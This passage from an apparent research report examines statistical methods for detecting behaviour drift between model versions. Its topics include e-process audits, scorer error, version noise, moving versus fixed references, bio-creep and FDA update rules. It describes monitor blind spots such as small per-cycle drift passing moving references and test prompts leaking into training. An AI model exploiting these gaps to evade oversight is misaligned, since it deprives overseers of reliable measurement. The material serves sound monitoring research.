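The monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted false-alarm probability. For an α of 5%, the threshold is 20. If the model has not changed, expected wealth never exceeds 1, however many prompts the audit uses. Ville's inequality (1939) then limits the chance that wealth *ever* reaches 20 to 5%. Similarly, a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and stops on reaching $20 can succeed at most 5% of the time. Otherwise, the average outcome would be worth more than the original dollar. Because the limit covers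 the whole run, the monitor can stop at an alarm or keep collecting answers when the result is unclear. A running total with this property is called an e-process.

A positive tolerance keeps the guarantee by making each bet slightly unfavourable. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two versions as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds exp(ε), so expected wealth still does not grow. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the distance is 2q times the change in the rate. With q close to ½, a tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows a change of about one percentage point.

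### What the audit detected

In the first experiment, Richter and colleagues took three open models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) and undid their safety training by fine-tuning them on 50,000 unsafe answers. They saved ten altered checkpoints of each. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, which estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic. With a tolerance of zero, α at 5% and up to 2,000 prompts, the audit detected even the least altered Llama checkpoints in almost 80% of runs. The more a checkpoint had changed, the fewer prompts it took to detect the change. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

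The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a conventional test run on all the data so far after every batch of 25, raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the models and in none for the third. The audit's rates were 4.2%, 0% and 0%. With only 24 runs per model, 8.3% is two runs and 4.2% is one, so the audit's mathematical guarantee is a stronger reason to prefer it than this difference in false alarms.

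The second experiment was closer to unintended drift. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation and turning code into text, and average toxicity rose. One of these models became more toxic than a comparison model deliberately trained to refuse less. To find a sensible tolerance, the researchers measured how far Llama 3 moved when they changed only its sampling settings, including the temperature, and got 0.0038. At that tolerance the audit, with up to 4,000 prompts, detected all five fine-tuned models in every run. Detection became rarer as they raised the tolerance towards each model's estimated distance from the original. For one model, 3 of 24 runs gave an alarm even though the tolerance was above that distance, which is more than 5% but could be chance.

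For translation from English into French and Spanish, the researchers set the tolerance at 0.0072, the distance that Llama 3 8B moved when the prompt included worked examples. They compared Llama with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that translates much better. Aya's average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 0.297, and Llama's was 0.168. The audit detected the difference in nearly all of the 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

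Repeating the experiment with larger models gave a different result. Worked examples raised the score of Llama 3 70B from 0.079 to 0.121, and the same method of choosing a tolerance gave 0.0604, about eight times the earlier value. Aya-23-35B scored 0.123, more than 50% above Llama 3 70B without examples, but the audit raised no alarm in ten runs of up to 600 prompts because the tolerance allowed a difference of that size. A monitor who bases the tolerance on a change that seems harmless should therefore check how large that change is.

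The distance is also hard to estimate. As the researchers trained the network on more data, their estimates for two altered models kept rising, so a tolerance estimated from a few thousand answers may not match one estimated from fifty thousand.

Stopping early saves many prompts when a change is large, but far fewer when it is small. For a single step from 10% to 10.2%, even the best possible bet would need about 270,000 prompts to bring wealth to 20. The 5% limit covers one comparison between two versions, not a series of comparisons.

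### Errors by the automatic scorer

If a scorer flags a share t of the answers that show the behaviour and a share f of those that do not, then

measured rate = f + (t − f) × true rate

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. A scorer with t at 90% and f at 5% turns a true rate of 10% into 13.5%, and 10.2% into 13.67%. Constant errors largely cancel in a comparison, as Kaplan argues, but the scorer still shrinks the change from 0.20 to 0.17 points, and the higher measured rate varies more between samples, so detecting one cycle of drift takes about 640,000 answers per version instead of 356,000. In practice, Kaplan's scorer for medical advice recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful, so changes in the rate of harmful advice looked about a quarter smaller than they were.

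Random inconsistency in scoring is a smaller problem. When Kaplan had his main scorer rate 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Its inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variance in his comparisons of self-interest, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a more consistent scorer. Richter and colleagues added random noise to their toxicity scores and found that the audit needed more prompts to reach the same detection rates. However, a consistent scorer can still be inaccurate if it makes the same mistake every time.

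To recover the true rate, the monitor can turn the formula around:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language-model scorers. The monitor has to estimate t and f from answers that people have labelled, and those estimates are uncertain too. If people label 500 answers and 50 of them show the behaviour, a formula from Feng and colleagues gives a standard error of about 1.0 points on the scorer's scale from the uncertainty in t and f. That is twice the sampling noise from 5,000 answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when t and f are close together.

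The correction is unnecessary for detecting a change if t and f are the same for both versions, because it multiplies the difference and its standard error by the same factor. It matters for reporting how large the change was.

The more serious risk is that t and f differ between versions. This can happen if the scorer changes, or if the scorer stays fixed but retraining alters the style of the answers. If a new style raises f from 5% to 5.2%, the measured rate goes up by 0.18 points even though the behaviour is as common as before. That is slightly more than the 0.17 points from a real cycle of drift, and scoring more answers would narrow the confidence interval without removing the error. People can label a fresh sample from each version as a check, but 450 labelled answers without the behaviour determine f only to within about 2 points. That is enough to detect a large scorer failure but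 not a shift of this size.

The choice of scoring model adds uncertainty that ordinary error bars leave out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that 95% confidence intervals that don't account for the choice of scoring model and the wording of its instructions contain the true value less often as the number of answers grows. The intervals get narrower but stay centred on a value that depends on those choices. Keeping the scoring model and its instructions fixed removes some of this uncertainty from a comparison between versions. Scoring some of the answers with a second model would show whether the apparent change depends on the first.

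A low measured rate can be especially misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automatic scorer for agents that handle transactions in conversation, which recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It concludes that, without independent human labels, a measured rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate. In the running example, a scorer that caught one in five cases and had no false positives would report a rate of 2% when the true rate was 10%. A cycle of drift would move the measured rate by 0.04 points, and detecting that change would take almost two million answers per version.

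## How much behaviour normally varies between versions

Even with a perfect scorer, a version's measured rate contains both sampling noise and version noise. Its variance is

variance = v² + p(1 − p)/n

where p is the usual rate, n is the number of independent answers, and v is the version noise, expressed as a standard deviation across versions.

Suppose the version noise in the running example is 1 percentage point. With 5,000 answers the sampling noise is 0.42 points, so the total is √(1² + 0.42²), or about 1.09 points. Using 20,000 answers halves the sampling noise but only lowers the total to 1.02 points, and adding more answers can never bring it below 1 point.

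A monitor who ignores version noise will also get far too many false alarms. With 5,000 answers per version, the ordinary 5% test raises an alarm when two measured rates differ by more than 1.18 points. If each version scatters by 1 point around the same level, this will happen 44% of the time. With 20,000 answers, the threshold falls to 0.59 points and the false alarm rate rises to 68%, because the extra answers make the test better at detecting real differences that have nothing to do with drift. Raising the threshold to allow for version noise restores the 5% rate, but it also raises the smallest increase that 5,000 answers can reliably detect from 1.7 points to 4.3, or from nine cycles of drift to about 22.

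### Repeated runs of one training recipe

The most direct way to measure version noise is to train several times with the same recipe and change only the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the order of the training examples. The variance of the results, minus the sampling variance, gives v². *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls this variation seed noise. It averages each run's score over the last few checkpoints before comparing runs, because scores also fluctuate within a run. Training a large model repeatedly is expensive, so the paper proposes estimating seed noise from the fluctuation among the final checkpoints of a single run.

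Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated the sources of variation by comparing 150 models with a billion weights each. The models covered 25 sets of pre-training data, with three pre-training runs per set and two rounds of safety training per run that differed only in the order of the examples. The researchers measured how often each model refused a fixed collection of harmful requests. With about 64,000 answers per model, sampling noise was at most about 0.2 points, but a single model typically lay 3.4 points from the average for its data. The pre-training data accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the particular pre-training run for 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples for the remaining 19%, a standard deviation of about 2 points.

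The variation between other repeated runs ranges from almost none to very large. In *PRISM* (2026), the standard deviation of accuracy across three post-training runs from the same checkpoint was mostly below 0.6 points, and at most 1.94. When Kaplan repeated two of his fine-tunes with a second seed, the shifts he measured changed by 1.1 and 0.3 points, well within his measurement error. But in *Projected Distillation* (2026), three runs of one method scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on a mathematics test, while sampling new answers from a single checkpoint typically changed scores by only about 0.6 points.

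In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) spent weeks building new sets of training data for a model that reasons in Greek and comparing the resulting scores. They then retrained one configuration with two other random seeds, and the three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe they had measured. The usual error bar for a test of that size, ±3.4 points, covers only variation from the choice of questions.

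Three runs are too few to estimate version noise precisely. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, their standard deviation of 4.4 points is compatible with a true value from about 2 to 28. Two of the runs were good and one was bad, which may also mean that training occasionally goes wrong, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest. In that case, chance deviations would cross an alarm line based on a normal distribution more often than expected.

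### Why some behaviours vary more than others

One behaviour of a model can vary much more between versions than another. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding it only for solving them. The solve rate ended between 34% and 49%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The share of failed attempts in which the model admitted failure ended between 26% and 90%, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points. Half of the runs finished above the starting model's admission rate and half below it, so retraining mostly spread the rate out instead of moving it in one direction.

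Very small changes produced such differences. In one experiment the researchers kept the seed and the data fixed and changed only how they divided each batch of examples for processing. The six divisions they tried are equivalent in exact arithmetic and differ only in rounding, but the rate of admission ranged from 19% to 85%. When they repeated a run with an identical setup, the result was the same to the last bit in all five attempts.

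To test whether this was specific to admitting failure, Feng, Goodman and colleagues added a polite phrase, "Thanks for the question", to the training examples. When nothing in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, its final rate varied between 0 and 90% across runs. When a marker in each prompt indicated whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. They conclude that behaviours vary most when training only weakly specifies when they should occur. The Greek model fits this pattern, since it kept reasoning in Greek in all three runs while its accuracy moved by several points. Smaller tests on Gemma and Phi models did not show as large a spread in admissions, so the size of the effect also depends on the model.

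A steady benchmark score is poor evidence that an unrelated behaviour is steady, so the monitor has to estimate the normal variation between versions separately for each behaviour.

### Successive releases of open models

An outside monitor usually cannot repeat a training run, but can compare published releases. Fan and colleagues tested three successive generations from each of four open model lines: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They gave every model the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, using three prompt wordings.

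Scores changed by an average of 8.00 points between one generation and the next, ignoring direction. The researchers simulated the effect of sampling alone, with the same true rate for all three generations in a line, and got an average change of 2.22 points. Of the 40 changes, 19 were downward. If all the variation beyond sampling were undirected and roughly normally distributed, it would correspond to version noise of about 7 points.

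That figure probably overstates the change between routine updates. A new generation is a much larger step than a round of fine-tuning, and some of the newer models also had more weights. Size explains little of the change, though, because the average was still 7.68 points when both generations had the same number of weights. The measurements also have weaknesses. Four of the five benchmarks are non-standard variants, two of which use labels derived by a simple rule, and the audit does not estimate how much the choice of 200 questions affected the results.

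The simulated reference is also approximate because it treats every score as independent. In fact, all the models answered the same questions, which lowers the noise in a comparison, and the three wordings reuse those questions, which raises it. Fan and colleagues therefore use the ratio of 3.6 between the observed and simulated changes to describe size, not to test significance. The audit supports remeasuring a score after every substantial release, but it does not give a value of v that a monitor could use for another model.

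### Noise that scatters and noise that adds up

A monitor also needs to know how the deviations in successive versions are related. With independent version noise, each version scatters afresh around the same level:

rateₜ = level + eₜ

Here eₜ is a random deviation with standard deviation v. A version that comes out 2 points high has no effect on the next one. With accumulating version noise, each version starts from where the last one ended:

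rateₜ = rateₜ₋₁ + eₜ

The deviations now add up, so after k cycles the rate has a standard deviation of v√k around its starting value. The spread grows with √k rather than k because some of the deviations cancel.

The table compares how much two versions would typically differ through noise alone, if v is 1 point, with the drift in the running example. It ignores sampling noise and the fact that a rate cannot fall below zero.

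| Cycles between the versions | Total drift (points) | Independent noise (SD, points) | Accumulating noise (SD, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 5 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.4 | 7.1 |

After 25 cycles, the drift is more than three times the independent noise and is easy to detect. If the noise accumulates, the drift is only one standard deviation, and a model with no drift would often have moved as far. Detecting the drift then means either waiting much longer or accepting more false alarms.

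The kind of noise should depend on how the developer trains each version. Retraining from a common base discards the previous version's weight changes, including any chance deviations, so the noise should be mostly independent between versions. Continuing to train the previous version keeps those deviations, so they may add up unless the training data or rewards correct them. This is an inference from how training works, and the evidence for it is indirect.

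The repeated runs that start from a common model support the first half of the argument. In the experiments on admitting failure, 20 runs from the same starting model scattered on both sides of it. Chang and colleagues' results also indicate that the base model has its own deviation, which every version trained from it would share. As long as the base stays the same, this deviation only sets the level around which versions scatter. If the developer replaces the base, even with one trained on the same data, anyone monitoring the outputs should expect a jump in that level.

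The closest evidence on continued training comes from Feng, Goodman and colleagues, who saved the complete state of a single run halfway through and continued from it ten times, changing only the later randomness. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the continuations ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%. The median standard deviation across the eight tests was 10 percentage points. New deviations can therefore arise late in training from an identical starting point. It is less clear whether they last, because a high rate at one stage only weakly predicted a high rate later. If the noise had simply accumulated, the runs would have kept more of their earlier ranking.

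*LLM2LLM* (2024) compared the two ways of training on accuracy rather than noise. Restarting from the pre-trained model in each round gave up to 9% better accuracy than continuing from the last checkpoint, possibly because continued training repeatedly overfitted to a small set of examples. If so, the change would build up through the weights, but in a consistent direction rather than at random.

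A monitor with a series of measurements can check whether changes accumulate by comparing changes over one cycle with changes over several. The two are equally large on average if the noise is independent, but if it accumulates, a change over two cycles is about 1.4 times as large as a change over one. A rough calculation from the scores that Fan and colleagues published shows no sign of accumulation in Qwen and Mistral, which stayed at 7 billion weights. Their scores moved by 7.5 points on average over one generation and 6.4 over two. In Yi and Gemma, which grew, the figures are 8.5 and 15.2. That ratio of 1.8 is higher than expected from accumulating noise, and most of the scores rose, which looks more like a trend. These results are only suggestive, because each group has just two model lines and the audit does not separate releases by how their developers trained them.

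### Drift without anyone steering

A rate can also keep moving in one direction without anyone intending it. Repeating a training run with new seeds does not reveal such a trend by itself, because all the runs share it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the final harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, but every fine-tuned model was substantially more harmful than the one it started from. The spread between seeds measured only the noise, so a monitor would have needed to include the original model in the comparison to detect the shift.

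In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when models learn from text that earlier models wrote. They fine-tuned a small base model on posts written by people, had it write new posts, and added these to a pool along with new human posts. The next generation trained on a sample from the pool, and they repeated the process for 20 generations. On one collection of tweets, the quality and variety of the output hardly changed when a sixteenth of the new posts came from the model. Both fell more when the share was an eighth or a quarter, and the losses levelled off at about a half.

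Each generation in this experiment began with a fresh base model, chosen from four, so changes passed from one generation to the next through the data rather than the weights. Retraining from a common base therefore does not guarantee independent noise if the developer reuses the model's answers, as happened with OpenAI's goblin metaphors.

The feedback loop strengthened, weakened or reversed the models' initial political lean, depending on the lean of the human posts. The losses in quality and variety also differed between collections, and text from one internet domain had little influence on what the models wrote for another. Anyone monitoring for drift therefore cannot assume that a feedback loop will strengthen every existing tendency, or that a stable rate on one type of text means the rates on other types are stable.

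Political leaning may also shift unintentionally as developers release newer and larger models. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that matches voters with parties. They used each model's agreement with the parties to place it on a scale where 0% is the centre of the Bundestag and 100% is its far left. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights averaged 9% left of centre, those with 32 billion averaged 14%, and the largest averaged 22%.

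The evidence for a trend over time is weaker. The two Llama 3 models were on average 3 points further left than the Llama 2 models of similar size. Translating the statements between German and English moved a model's position by an average of 3.5 points in either direction. With so few statements and only two pairs of models, a difference of 3 points could easily be version noise.

### Subtracting what other behaviours have in common

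Some version noise affects several behaviours at once. If a training cycle makes a model's answers longer, for example, the rates of flattery and of unnecessary warnings may both go up. A monitor who suspects drift in flattery can track the difference between the two rates, using warnings as a comparison behaviour that shares the noise but not the suspected change.

If both behaviours have version noise v and the correlation between their deviations is ρ, the noise in the difference is

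remaining version noise = v × √(2(1 − ρ))

Subtracting the comparison behaviour reduces 1 point of version noise to 0.45 if the correlation is 0.9. A correlation of 0.5 gives no reduction, and a lower one adds noise. The monitor must also score answers for the comparison behaviour, which adds sampling noise. With 5,000 separate answers for each behaviour and rates near 10%, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the total noise from 1.09 points to 0.75. Increasing the sample to 20,000 answers each reduces it further to 0.54, so extra answers become useful again once the shared version noise is removed.

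Such high correlations may be rare. In the audit by Fan and colleagues, changes in truthfulness and fairness scores had a correlation of 0.59, and neither correlated clearly with changes in safety scores. At 0.59, the extra sampling noise in the example would cancel the benefit of subtracting, though multiplying the comparison rate's deviation from its usual level by 0.59 before subtracting it would still help a little. Leaving out the step from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, where truthfulness and fairness both fell sharply, reduces the correlation in the published scores to about 0.1.

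The monitor therefore has to check on earlier versions that subtracting a comparison behaviour reduces the noise, and has to choose that behaviour before looking at the suspected change. Choosing it afterwards makes it too easy to pick one that happens to make the difference look large or small. The solve rate in the arithmetic experiments would have been a bad choice, because it stayed fairly steady while admissions of failure swung widely, so subtracting it would have left most of the noise. The comparison behaviour must also be unaffected by whatever is causing the drift. If that cause raises the suspected behaviour by 0.2 points per cycle and the comparison by 0.1, subtracting removes half of the signal.

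The same subtraction can remove some scoring errors. If a new writing style makes the scorer wrongly flag more answers for both behaviours, the part of the error they share cancels out.

A developer can also train a comparison version. Kaplan measured the effect of fine-tuning on harmful medical advice by comparing the resulting model with one fine-tuned for the same amount on correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two reflects the content of the answers rather than the side effects of fine-tuning. This method requires a second training run. Each run also has its own chance deviations, so a single pair can still differ by more than the effect being measured.

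Another option is to reduce the noise during training. Feng, Goodman and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its starting point on failed attempts. Across 20 runs, the standard deviation of the rate of admission fell from 18.9 points to 8.9. The small model also made less progress on the arithmetic puzzles, which explained part of the reduction.

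## Comparing with the previous version or with a fixed one

A monitor who knows how much a behaviour rate normally varies still has to choose which earlier version to compare a new one with. A fixed reference is one version used for every comparison, such as the one a regulator certified, and a moving reference is always the version just before the new one. Developers have a good reason to use a moving reference when they test an update, because it isolates the effect of the latest training cycle, but it is a poor choice for detecting drift.

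### What a moving reference lets through

Suppose the monitor in the running example uses a moving reference and a tolerance of 1 percentage point. If the true rate rises by 0.2 points per cycle, every new version is well within the tolerance and passes. After 50 cycles the rate has risen by 10 points, from 10% to 20%, which is ten times the tolerance. A moving reference limits the change in each cycle but not the total change.

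Sampling noise makes little difference to this. With 5,000 answers per version, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of about 0.6 points. If the monitor raises an alarm only when the increase is significantly larger than 1 point, at the 5% level, the measured increase has to be at least about 2 points. The chance of any alarm in 50 cycles is then about 13%, and such an alarm would result mostly from sampling noise.

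When the same test compares each new version with the original, the difference to detect grows with each cycle. The true difference reaches the tolerance after five cycles. The chance of an alarm is about one half at the tenth comparison and 80% at the 13th, when the true rate is 12.6%.

A moving reference also gives the monitor only one chance to catch a jump. If the test misses it, the changed version becomes the next reference, and later comparisons no longer show the jump. With a fixed reference, the jump shows up in every later comparison. The audit by Richter and colleagues shares the weakness of a moving reference if the monitor runs it only on neighbouring versions with a positive tolerance, and so does the endpoint monitoring that compared neighbouring days.

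The measurements still contain the drift. If the monitor measures each version once and keeps the results, the differences between consecutive versions add up exactly to the difference between the newest version and the original. Running totals such as CUSUM rely on this. But if the monitor measures both versions again for every comparison, the errors add up too. After 50 cycles, the total would have a standard error of about 5 points, compared with 0.7 for a direct comparison with the original.

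### Bio-creep in medicine

Drug trials have the same problem. When an effective treatment already exists, a trial may test only whether a new one is not much worse, perhaps because the new one is cheaper or easier to take. In these non-inferiority trials, researchers set a margin in advance for how much worse the new drug can be. Suppose the existing drug cures 80% of patients and the margin is 5 points. A new drug that cures 77% can pass. If the next trial uses that drug as its reference, one that cures 74% can pass too, although it is 6 points worse than the original. Researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep.

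*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies how bio-creep could arise in diagnostic software whose maker keeps retraining it. Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only algorithms that stayed the same afterwards. That year it proposed letting makers agree on a procedure in advance and then release updates without further review. The proposal left the statistical rules open, and the paper compares several candidates.

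It evaluates the software on two measures: sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable relative to an earlier version if neither measure is worse by more than the margin and at least one is better. For example, ContaCT, a program that flags suspected blocked arteries in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. With a margin of 5 points, an update to 84.5% and 90.25% would be acceptable. A second update, to 85.75% and 87.75%, would also be acceptable relative to the first. Each update improves one measure, but after both, the program is 1.25 points worse than the original on each measure.

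The null hypothesis is that the update is unacceptable, so the maker has to show that it is acceptable. A small sample therefore makes approval harder, whereas in ordinary drift tests, which assume that nothing has changed, it makes it easier for a changed version to pass. The test needs large samples. With a margin of 1 point in the running example, an unchanged version would pass only about half the time with 5,000 answers per version. Passing 80% of the time would take about 11,000 per version.

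The paper begins with two simple policies. Under Baseline, the maker may release any update shown to be acceptable relative to the original version in a test at the 5% level. Under Reset, the update is compared with the most recently approved version instead.

Neither policy guarantees an error rate over a long series of updates. If a maker proposes 100 updates that are all just outside the margin, about five will pass a 5% test by chance. Each policy also compares an update with only one reference, so Reset can approve a long decline in small steps, and Baseline can approve an update that loses everything the software has gained since the original.

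### Limiting errors over a series of updates

Feng and colleagues define error rates for the whole series. They count an approval as bad if the update is unacceptable relative to *any* version approved before it. The Bad Approval Count (BAC) is the expected number of such approvals within a window of recent periods.

To keep the count below 0.2 over a window of 15 periods, the BAC policy divides the 0.2 among the updates proposed in the window. If it divides evenly, it tests each update at a level of about 1.3% instead of 5%. Once an update leaves the window, its share becomes available again. With an infinite window, no share would ever become available again, so it would become almost impossible to approve anything.

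The policy tests each update against every previously approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. The tests don't need a stricter significance level as the number of approved versions grows. A bad update is unacceptable relative to at least one earlier version, so it can be approved only if it passes the test against the first such version. The probability of that is at most the significance level of that one test.

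The BAC policy can be too strict for software that is mostly improving. The Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios (BABR) policy accounts for progress by limiting the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved at least as good as the last benchmark on both measures and better on one. Each new benchmark raises the denominator, which leaves room for more tests. The policy applies a similar limit to versions wrongly named as benchmarks. The denominator counts benchmarks instead of approvals because a maker could collect approvals without progress by alternating between two versions that are acceptable relative to each other.

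### How the policies performed

The researchers simulated each policy 50 times in several scenarios, with a margin of 5 points. In the first scenario in the table, every proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures switched roles with each update. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 periods, then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of recovery. In the third, every proposal was 4 points better than the version in use. Specificity was always close to sensitivity, so the table gives only sensitivity.

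| Policy | Gradual decline (final) | Rise, then decline and recovery (final) | Large improvements (average over the run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Under gradual decline, Reset approved about nine updates and lost more than 7 points. Baseline lost less than 1 point because it always compared proposals with the original version. In the second scenario, Baseline did worst of the four update policies. Once the software had improved by about 10 points, even a proposal much worse than the current version was still better than the original. Baseline approved about 42 updates on average, and up to 6.3 of the approvals in a window were bad.

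Reset did well in the second scenario, but it may not do as well when monitoring a single behaviour rate. In that scenario, an update must be better on at least one measure to be acceptable, and both measures appear to have declined together, so a declining version would usually have failed. A plain tolerance on one rate does not require any improvement, so a version with a small enough decline would pass.

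BAC and BABR avoided serious losses in both scenarios but made slower progress. With large improvements, BAC's average sensitivity was 1.8 points below Reset's. In another scenario, the maker retrained the software on accumulating data, and all the update policies ended with a sensitivity of about 95%. Average sensitivity over the run was 82.5% for BAC, 84.0% for Reset and 92.2% for a policy that approved every update. Approving every update is fastest when the updates are good, but it gives no protection against bad ones.

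The paper concedes that its policies cannot limit errors indefinitely without greatly slowing improvement. It suggests that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

### When the patients change as well

The guarantees for BAC and BABR also require patients and data to stay reasonably stable. In one simulation, the accuracy of the proposed updates and that of the approved version rose and fell at different times, so updates that were worse on average sometimes looked better. BAC finished with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the original version would have had 77.3% without any updates.

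*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a method for approving updates when the population changes over time. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving every update to approving none, and gives more weight to those that have recently led to smaller errors. The software can also decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss. If the population changes by no more than a known amount from one period to the next, suitable settings keep the average loss below that fixed loss plus a margin.

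No single strategy was best in all four simulations. Repeatedly testing against a fixed standard worked well when the population was stable but badly when it shifted just after each approval. The combined method, which chooses among 12 strategies, did at least as well as the best of the four simple strategies in every simulation. The guarantee requires being able to decline and having correct labels for a sample of cases in every period.

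Feng also shows that a model can get worse when nobody changes it. One model predicted deaths in intensive care from hospital records covering 2009 to 2019, and its loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over that period. Another, trained on Yelp reviews from January 2008, predicted reviews' star ratings. Its average error rose from 0.85 stars to 1.15 by the end of the data in 2018.

A fixed version's old results are a reliable standard only if the test data stay the same. Someone who compared a new model's error on 2018 reviews with the old model's error on 2008 reviews would mistake a change in the reviews for a change in the model. Running both models on the same reviews avoids this, as does running both versions of a language model on the same specified set of prompts.

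### The US rules

US law now allows the arrangement the FDA proposed in 2019. A maker can file a predetermined change control plan and then make the changes it covers without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (current edition August 2025) says the plan should describe the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their effects.

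In the December 2024 edition, the FDA recommends comparing each updated device with both the original and the last modified version, and asks makers to describe the cumulative impact of all the planned changes. One example concerns software that warns of sudden deterioration in hospital patients. The maker wants to reduce false alarms, but the software's sensitivity has to stay within a set margin of the original device's. Small losses in sensitivity over repeated updates therefore cannot add up to more than that margin.

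The guidance is not binding, and it leaves the margin and the statistical tests to each plan. Its example gives the margin only as "z%". The guidance calls for the comparisons that would reveal bio-creep but, unlike BAC, does not limit errors over a series of updates.

Many medical devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate. If the predicate has changed under a plan, the U.S. Code fixes the reference for this comparison at the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those changes. The FDA notes that the changed device can itself become a predicate, but only after a new submission and clearance.

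There is little experience with these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, a news report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes a study covering 2023 to 2025 that found most makers of AI-enabled devices were not using the plans. The rules apply to medical devices, not to chat models in general, but a drift monitor could adopt the same double comparison.

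### When a fixed reference goes out of date

Developers also change behaviour on purpose, and a fixed reference becomes less useful as those changes accumulate. Suppose the behaviour in the running example is unwanted, and the developer reduces its rate from 10% to 5%. If the rate then drifts up by 0.2 points per cycle, a comparison with the original version will show an improvement for the next 25 cycles. The rate will not exceed the original by 1 point until the 30th. This is how Baseline failed in the second simulation. If the developer instead raises a wanted behaviour from 10% to 14%, every later comparison will raise an alarm, and the monitor will no longer learn anything from the alarms.

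One remedy is to keep several references of different ages. A monitor might compare each new version with the previous one, the versions from 5 and 25 cycles earlier, and the original. A drift of 0.2 points per cycle adds up to 1 point over 5 cycles and 5 points over 25. In the example where the rate first fell to 5%, the 25-cycle comparison would eventually show the full 5-point rise, while the comparison with the original would still show no problem.

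Comparing each version with more references produces more false alarms. The BAC policy avoids this problem because an update has to pass every test, but a drift monitor usually raises an alarm if any one comparison looks suspicious. Four comparisons with a 1% false-alarm rate each could produce a false alarm in up to 4% of cycles, so the average run length might fall from 100 cycles to 25. To keep it at 100, the monitor can use a false-alarm rate of 0.25% for each comparison. With 5,000 answers per version, the increase needed to trigger an alarm then rises from about 1.4 points to 1.7.

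Using several references still doesn't show which changes the developer intended. A reviewer has to decide that, and may then adopt the current version as a new fixed reference. Each time, a change within the tolerance can become part of the new standard. With a tolerance of 1 point and a new reference every ten cycles, up to 5 points of drift could accumulate over 50 cycles without any version differing from its current fixed reference by more than the tolerance. That is far less than the 50 points a moving reference would allow, but still five times the tolerance. Recording the total change since the original version would at least show the reviewer how much change earlier reviews had accepted.

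### When test prompts enter the training data

A fixed set of prompts keeps comparisons consistent, but it may not stay secret. Cursor trains Composer on its users' sessions, for example, so prompts sent through the ordinary product could end up in a later training cycle. Even if the prompts never enter the training data, a developer might use the test results to decide what to change. In either case, the measured rate can stay at 10% on the fixed prompts while the rate on similar prompts rises.

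The FDA asks makers to keep test data away from the people who develop the model. It also asks makers who plan to reuse a test set how they will prevent the results from gradually revealing what the set contains.

A monitor can avoid reusing prompts by preparing a large bank of them at the start, dividing it at random into sets and using each set once. Fifty cycles with 5,000 prompts each would need 250,000 prompts. Random division makes the sets alike apart from sampling noise. If the monitor instead writes new prompts each cycle, its method has to stay the same too. If a language model writes the prompts, a change in that model between cycles could make them more or less likely to draw out the behaviour.

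The monitor can check for leaks by repeating some old prompts alongside the new ones. If the rate on the old prompts clearly differs from the rate on the new ones, the model may have learned the old prompts. With 5,000 answers to each group, however, this check can reliably detect only a gap of about 1.7 points. A leak with a smaller effect could still hide several cycles of drift.

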